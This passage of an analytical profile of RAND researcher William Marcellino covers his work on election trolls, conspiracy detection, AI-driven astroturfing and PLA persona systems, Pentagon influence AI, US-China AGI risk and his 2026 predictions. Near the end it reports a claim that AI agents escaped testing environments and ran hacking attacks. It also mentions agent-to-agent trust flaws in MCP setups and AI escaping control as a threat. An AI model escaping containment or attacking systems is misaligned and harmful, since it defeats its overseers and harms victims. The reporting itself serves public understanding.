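Some hashtags gave more specific evidence of coordination. After Bernie Sanders won the Nevada caucuses, #berniewon spread mainly through accounts that used no other trending hashtag in the data, and many of them had high troll scores. A misspelled hashtag, #buttigeig, spread among pro-Trump accounts in a tweet about Hunter Biden that had little to do with Pete Buttigieg. An unusually high share of the accounts that retweeted it were superconnectors. Coordination could explain both cases, but excited supporters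 could also explain the first, and a popular tweet could explain the second, since retweeting copies the misspelling.

Even if the accounts were coordinated, this evidence does not show that they were foreign. Investigators had established who ran the 2016 trolls, and the model learned what those trolls' tweets looked like. It had no examples of fake accounts run by Americans, so it could not learn to tell them from Russian ones. Marcellino and colleagues acknowledged that they could not firmly attribute the activity to anyone. They inferred a likely foreign source because the tactics resembled Russia's earlier ones and served its interests. But an American group trying to inflame the same arguments could have used the same tactics. RAND's 2020 press release was headlined "Coordinated Efforts on Twitter to Interfere in the U.S. Presidential Election Are Likely Foreign", which gave readers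 the conclusion without the caveat about attribution.

A review of the election by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) gives more reason to consider a domestic source. The institute found that Russia and Iran had both tried to interfere, but that disinformation from Americans had spread farther online than anything from abroad. Many Americans could therefore have written the troll-like posts in 2020, though a foreign operation on Twitter is still possible.

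Identifying an account's owner takes other kinds of evidence. When Marcellino advised journalists at the National Press Foundation on investigating suspicious accounts, he recommended image-search tools such as Google Images and TinEye, which can show that a profile picture belongs to someone else. Even then, an investigator usually needs the platform's login or payment records to find out who runs the account.

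The election study did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind. A later report in the series, *Countering Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* (Posard, Reininger and Helmus, 2021), looked at how people react to such material. It found that a public service announcement about interference seemed particularly relevant to participants after interviewers told them that content they had just seen came from Russia. This suggests that naming the source makes a warning more effective, which makes it more important to identify the source correctly.

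### Conspiracy theories

Google's Jigsaw unit, which works on threats from technology, asked RAND for a better way to detect conspiracy theories among huge numbers of posts. For *Detecting Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*, Marcellino, Helmus and colleagues (2021) collected 150,000 posts, with 30,000 on each of four subjects (alien visits, the dangers of vaccines, the origins of COVID-19 and "white genocide") and 30,000 ordinary tweets for comparison. The team found the conspiracy posts with search terms and refined the results with software and by hand. It then used its models for two tasks, identifying a post's subject and distinguishing posts that promoted the theory from those that merely discussed it.

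The team tested BERT, a transformer, with and without stance on 2,450 posts it had held back from training. Adding stance raised accuracy on the first task from 66% to 79%. Accuracy rose most for posts about aliens, from 52% to 87%, but reached only 61% for posts about COVID-19.

On the harder second task, adding stance raised accuracy from 64% to 75%. The number of innocent posts the model wrongly flagged fell from 719 to 312, but the number of promotional posts it missed rose from 166 to 311, about a third of the total. Marcellino and colleagues emphasised the drop in wrongly flagged posts, because platforms do not want to remove legitimate ones. A health agency trying to track anti-vaccine claims might prefer the model without stance.

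Stance may have helped mainly because the transformer had too little training for the job. The team said that fully training BERT for this purpose was beyond the project's scope but might have produced equally good results. Marcellino's later work with Johnson supports this explanation, since stance added almost nothing to their transformer when they sorted conspiracy comments.

The test was also easier than real use would be. The ordinary tweets came from 2015 and the conspiracy posts from early 2020, so a model could partly tell them apart by the events they mentioned. Sarcasm was another problem, because a joke about a theory can use the same words as a sincere claim. The team removed posts that carried a sarcasm tag, posts with "white genocide" in quotation marks, and posts containing the word "conspiracy", which believers did not use. This cleaned the data but also removed some of the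 posts a model would be most likely to misclassify.

The stance categories were more useful for describing how each group argued. Anti-vaccine posts often appealed to health and safety, values that most doctors share. The "white genocide" posts were openly racist and described an existential threat, but their writers also argued at length with critics. The team suggested that reasoned debate might therefore reach some of them. That is a hopeful reading, because people can argue at length with no intention of changing their minds.

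The team also reviewed 108 earlier studies and found that correcting false health claims reliably helps the general public, but that corrections have mixed results with committed believers. The team recommended engaging openly and sympathetically with believers, and reaching out to moderate members who might influence the rest. For example, people who are merely hesitant about vaccines could pass messages on to anti-vaccine groups.

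The Sociable, a technology news site, objected to this advice in *Google-backed RAND report recommends infiltrating & subverting online conspiracy groups from within* (2021), presenting it as a plan for planting official messages. "Infiltrating" is unfair, since the team called for transparency and did not propose secret members. But the plan depends on outsiders choosing insiders to carry their message, and the team compared it to companies' use of social media influencers. Whether the plan is manipulative depends on whether the messengers disclose who approached them, which the recommendation did not address.

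Jigsaw also published an article about the study, *Conspiracy Theories Have Much in Common* (2021), whose full title suggests that the theories' differences may help identify when they turn violent. The RAND team compared what people wrote, not what they did later, so its models cannot predict violence.

### Other subjects and access to data

Marcellino has applied the same tools to very different material. *Public policy research applications of DocuScope's linguistic taxonomy* discusses Arabic documents from Osama bin Laden's archive and answers to a survey of US special operations forces. It also covers *News in a Digital Age* (2019), in which he, Jennifer Kavanagh and others examined whether American news had become more subjective. He also worked with Collins, Eberhart and others on a project about a mental health campaign.

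The social media studies would be much harder to repeat today. Helmus and colleagues chose Twitter partly because nearly all its tweets, profiles and links between users were open to researchers. In 2023 the company, now called X, ended free access and priced large collections of data beyond what most academic teams can afford. Reddit began charging for large-scale access the same year, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but only to study risks within the EU.

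Even in 2020, Marcellino's team could not use its best troll model because the team did not have all of each account's tweets. The team suggested that the platforms use the method themselves, since they have all the tweets. The platforms also have account records that could show who is behind a campaign.

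## What has he done and said about generative AI?

All the posts in Marcellino's studies of trolls and conspiracy theories predated ChatGPT. In 2023 he began to study what could happen once AI wrote such posts. He did much of this work with Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a RAND policy researcher who specialised in China's strategies for manipulating social media.

### The 2023 forecast

*The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (2023), which Marcellino wrote with Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Amanda Kerrigan, Lev Navarre Chao and Jackson Smith, divides online manipulation into three generations. In the first generation, simple programs posted text that people had written. They ran around the clock and could not hold a conversation, so they were easy to spot. Second-generation accounts were active at more human hours, could reply a little, and shared early deepfakes, such as the 2022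 video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his troops to surrender. The third generation uses generative AI to give every fake account its own text and images.

The team thought AI would improve fake online accounts more than the messages they spread. It described an invented friend who talks about last week's game, posts pictures of the dog and only occasionally mentions politics. Thousands of such accounts could make a fringe opinion look popular, a tactic called astroturfing.

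Before LLMs, such accounts were expensive because people had to write the posts. An operator could pay for skilled writers, or save money by posting the same text from many accounts, which often got them caught. An LLM can vary the wording, answer replies and imitate a regional dialect. The team estimated that 100 labelled examples might be enough to teach a model to write like a particular kind of person, and five to ten pictures enough to teach an image model to depict one. Building GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million, but an operator can use a model that someone else has built.

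Marcellino and his colleagues exaggerated when they said that costs do not increase with scale. Each extra fake person adds a small cost because every post takes some computing, and the team itself estimated that running ChatGPT might cost $100,000 a day. The operator must still open accounts and get real people to pay attention to them. The team acknowledged that nobody knew how much social media influence campaigns, however convincing, affect the real world.

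### Evidence from the Chinese military

The team had no evidence that Beijing was already using generative AI to write and publish posts. It based its case on the writings of researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), some of whom had been interested in faking content since at least 2005. In 2018, researchers from Base 311, the PLA unit responsible for public opinion warfare, published what was probably a guide to manipulating Facebook. They advised joining existing groups, chatting about harmless subjects and introducing politics later.

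That takes people who know the language and culture, and PLA researchers often complained that they had too few. In Taiwan, some posts had been recognizable as coming from China because they used the mainland's simplified characters. LLMs could help with both problems.

The team's main example was Li Bicheng, a career PLA researcher. In 2019, Li and two co-authors complained that existing bots ignored differences in personality, occupation and age, which made their posts easy to identify and delete. They proposed a system that would take orders from a command centre, write posts in a suitable style, choose when to publish them, and coordinate many artificial personas. In January 2023, Li published work on making generated text more emotional, using a version of BERT, the model Marcellino's team had used to detect conspiracy theories.

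These writings show that some military researchers wanted such a system and understood what they lacked, but not that the PLA had built one. Li listed a university as his employer, but the team inferred from his co-authors that he still had military ties. Other PLA authors were less enthusiastic. According to a 2023 article in the military's newspaper, full military use of generative AI was still relatively far off. The team also wondered whether the Communist Party would let AI depart from its official line, even abroad. If it did not, fake Taiwanese voters would have to repeat Beijing's slogans, and few people would believe them even if their grammar was natural.

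### Proposed remedies

The team assumed that generative AI would be available everywhere and that no government could regulate all of it. Safeguards in ChatGPT would not stop a state with its own model. Detection software also looked unpromising because a user could fool OpenAI's own detector by asking ChatGPT to vary its words.

Marcellino and colleagues therefore emphasised the accounts more. They urged platforms to make accounts harder to open and to remove fake ones. They also discussed giving researchers access to platform data, recording where pictures and documents come from, and restricting exports of AI chips. Requiring users to prove their identity, as banks do, would make huge networks of fake people much harder to run, but it would also take away the anonymity that protects people who criticise their governments. The team raised these ideas for debate and did not call any of them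 an easy choice.

The diplomatic proposals included talks with China and a public statement of the principles that would govern America's own use of the technology. The team also wanted the United States to watch for Chinese models trained on Taiwanese text, because finding one could give early warning of an operation.

### How the forecast has held up

The team wrote that generative AI could make it possible to target the whole United States with tailored content by 2024. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino (2023) were more measured about current operations in *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation*, an October essay for Time. They discussed a Chinese network that Meta had exposed. More than half a million Facebook users followed at least one of its accounts, but people rather than AI still seemed to run it, and it had achieved little.

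US intelligence agencies reached a similar judgement during the 2024 election. *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees those agencies, reported that AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. An official quoted by Michigan Public (2024) called AI "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool". Russia had produced the most AI content about the election. China was using AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to inflame arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but not to favour a particular result.

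Since then, Chinese operators have used AI much as the team expected. In June 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably from China, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). A year later, OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) described users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT write posts against American data centres in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. These posts closely resemble the astroturfing in the 2023 forecast.

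The South China Morning Post, however, reported in *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says* that these efforts had little or no apparent effect. OpenAI found that most posts in a related operation attracted little or no engagement, and put the operation in the lowest category on a scale of how far such campaigns spread.

AI has not removed the need for labour either. In February 2026, OpenAI exposed a Chinese law enforcement effort to suppress dissent, which it described as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that Chinese operators do not always rely on one model, which supports the team's doubts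 about safeguards in a single product.

These cases probably understate the threat, because OpenAI can catch only people who use its services, and the most convincing fake accounts are the hardest to find. So Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, treats such company reports as a glimpse of what foreign governments are doing. Still, undiscovered operations cannot count as evidence for the forecast. The team was right about the tactic and probably about the falling cost, but no one has yet shown the revolutionary effect.

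Some recent operations have also gained credibility through sources people already trust, a method the team did not emphasise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a fake video from October 2026, linked to Russia, that accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its false claims. The Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes another Russian operation, which tried to place invented research papers on real academic sites. The 2023 team was right that the messenger matters, but a trusted chatbot or research site may be more useful to a propagandist than a large number of invented friends.

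### AI for the Pentagon's own influence activities

In 2025 Marcellino led a study of how the Pentagon could acquire generative AI for its efforts to influence people abroad. He wrote it with Jonathan Welch, Brittany Clayton, Stephen Webber and Thomas Goode. The Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, a Pentagon office that develops tools for unconventional conflicts, commissioned it.

The team interviewed 18 experts from the Defense Department, private companies and government research organisations, and held a workshop with 24 people from military influence units. The Information Professionals Association gives these figures in *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI*.

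The main finding of RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) was that the Pentagon needed generative AI to compete with its adversaries but had invested too little and had no overall plan. Units were buying tools separately, which led to duplication. The team recommended buying widely useful tools, such as ChatGPT, for the whole department and leaving specialised ones to the units that need them. It also called for better training, faster purchasing, and coordination by the Pentagon's information policy office.

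The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025) is hostile to the project but quotes the full report at length. Some of the proposed uses are mundane, such as translating equipment manuals, but others involve deception. Field units wanted to clone voices, for instance to imitate an enemy commander and persuade troops to surrender. The fake video of Ukraine's president, which the 2023 team had used as an example of disinformation, had essentially the same purpose.

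Armies have long tried to deceive enemy soldiers, which is easier to defend than deceiving civilians. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, made a similar distinction in The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025). He would not worry much if foreign soldiers were misled about the time and direction of a raid. The article was about a US Special Operations Command wish list with broader uses, including AI that could "suppress dissenting arguments" online and tailor messages to people who tried to discredit American messages.

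Marcellino defended the development of such systems, telling The Intercept that China and Russia were already running large AI-enabled campaigns and that "countering those campaigns likely requires AI at-scale responses". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that the same technology can be used for defence and attack, so the United States could use it as its adversaries do. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, doubted that the technology would work. He said Russia's AI influence program was "not very good" and that an AI asked about an unfamiliar country would probably tell officers what they wanted to hear.

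Brooking's second point is a problem for another idea from the workshop, testing messages on a chatbot that stands in for the target audience. If the chatbot's responses don't match the audience's, the test could favor a bad message and make the planners more confident in it. The Pentagon would still need to test messages on real people.

Marcellino's argument is stronger for analysis than for persuasion. His own studies showed that nobody can read millions of hostile posts without software, but this does not prove that AI-written messages are the best answer to AI-written propaganda. The 2023 paper mostly proposed other remedies, such as removing fake accounts and making platforms more open to researchers. The 2025 interviews and workshop could show which tools were wanted by influence units, but not whether those tools would change anyone's mind.

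The 2025 team did warn that AI could increase the damage from a bad decision, for instance by reaching the wrong audience, harming civilians or undermining American credibility. It also noted that it was becoming harder to avoid affecting people in the United States, whom military influence activities are not supposed to target. The main safeguards it proposed were training and guidelines for using AI-generated material, but it left the Pentagon to write the guidelines. Special Operations Command told The Intercept that existing policy already requires human oversight. That oversight may be harder to provide if AI produces messages faster than people can read them.

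### The United States, China and AGI

In August 2025 Marcellino and Michael Chase, a RAND specialist on China, published a paper on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might push the United States and China towards conflict or cooperation. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

They used a framework that their colleague Jim Mitre had presented to the Senate. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the world's best programmers. The five problems are a sudden decisive weapon, a broader shift in national power, help for amateurs who want to build weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts on its own, and instability during the race to build AGI.

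A government that expects a decisive weapon has good reason to keep its work secret. But neither government gains if a terrorist learns to make a pathogen or an AI escapes control, so these risks are more promising subjects for an agreement. According to RAND's newsletter, Chase and Marcellino concluded that "at least some degree of cooperation" would probably leave both countries better placed to avoid the worst outcomes. They did not expect cooperation to happen by itself and wanted careful diplomacy to begin immediately.

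Any such agreement will be hard to make credible, because software is much easier to copy or hide than missiles, which inspectors can count. The 2023 paper had already warned that a US statement of principles on AI would probably not reassure Beijing, because the two governments trust each other so little.

### RAND's AI tools and his predictions for 2026

In his February 2026 interview with RAND, Marcellino described several of the LLM tools he oversees there. One helps researchers design wargames, another answers questions by searching thousands of RAND reports, and a third scans existing research on a topic. He gave the most detail about a tool that analyses interview transcripts. If researchers interview 100 or 200 people about a health programme, the tool matches up their answers and reports what worked, what did not and why. He said the tools made RAND's work faster and better, but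 gave no figures for their accuracy.

He also explained how he works around LLMs' tendency to give the most common answer in their training data. When he asks about an unfamiliar subject, he has the model outline beginner, intermediate and advanced levels of understanding. He then asks what beginners get wrong and which technical terms would help him find expert work.

Marcellino expected large productivity gains from AI to start appearing in 2026. He compared AI to the software of the 1980s, which he said made knowledge workers much more productive and raised their median wages sharply. The comparison may point to a longer wait than he suggested, because computers spread through American offices in the 1980s but national productivity growth did not pick up strongly until the mid-1990s.

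He also predicted that 2026 would bring "a massive cybersecurity incident". Businesses were connecting AI agents through the model context protocol (MCP), a standard that links AI systems to tools and data. He said these systems trust any request that seems to come from a higher level of control, so an attacker who gets in once can move through the whole system.

Serious incidents did follow. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa, who wrote that swarms of AI agents had escaped their testing environments that summer and carried out sophisticated hacking attacks. This supports Marcellino's general warning, but he had described attackers breaking into companies' agents, not agents carrying out the attacks themselves. He also did not say how large an incident would have to be to count as massive.

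He was less successful in predicting what LLMs could not do. He called them "brittle", by which he meant that they find patterns but have no memory, cannot handle symbolic thought and will always fail as problems become more complex. He said they could learn from millions of maths problems but could not "do" maths. RAND had published similar doubts a year earlier. AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) summarises a RAND report's view that LLMs relied on memorisation and often failed when someone reworded a simple problem.

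The claim about mathematics was proved wrong before the year ended. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026, as the company reported that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. Nobody had proved it before, so the models could not have memorised the answer. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone could still argue that the models lack real understanding, but "can't do maths" would then not help anyone predict which problems they will fail to solve.

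Marcellino's argument that people will remain necessary does not depend on that claim. He pointed out that a model good enough to win gold in a maths competition might also answer that a person can be in two places at once by joining a video call. An AI that proves a famous conjecture can still make mistakes like that, so someone has to check its work. He expected people to be needed for "a long time", but that depends on how quickly the mistakes become rarer and how many of them software can catch. Lean can catch a false step in a proof, but no comparable program can check whether a summary of 200 interviews left out something important.
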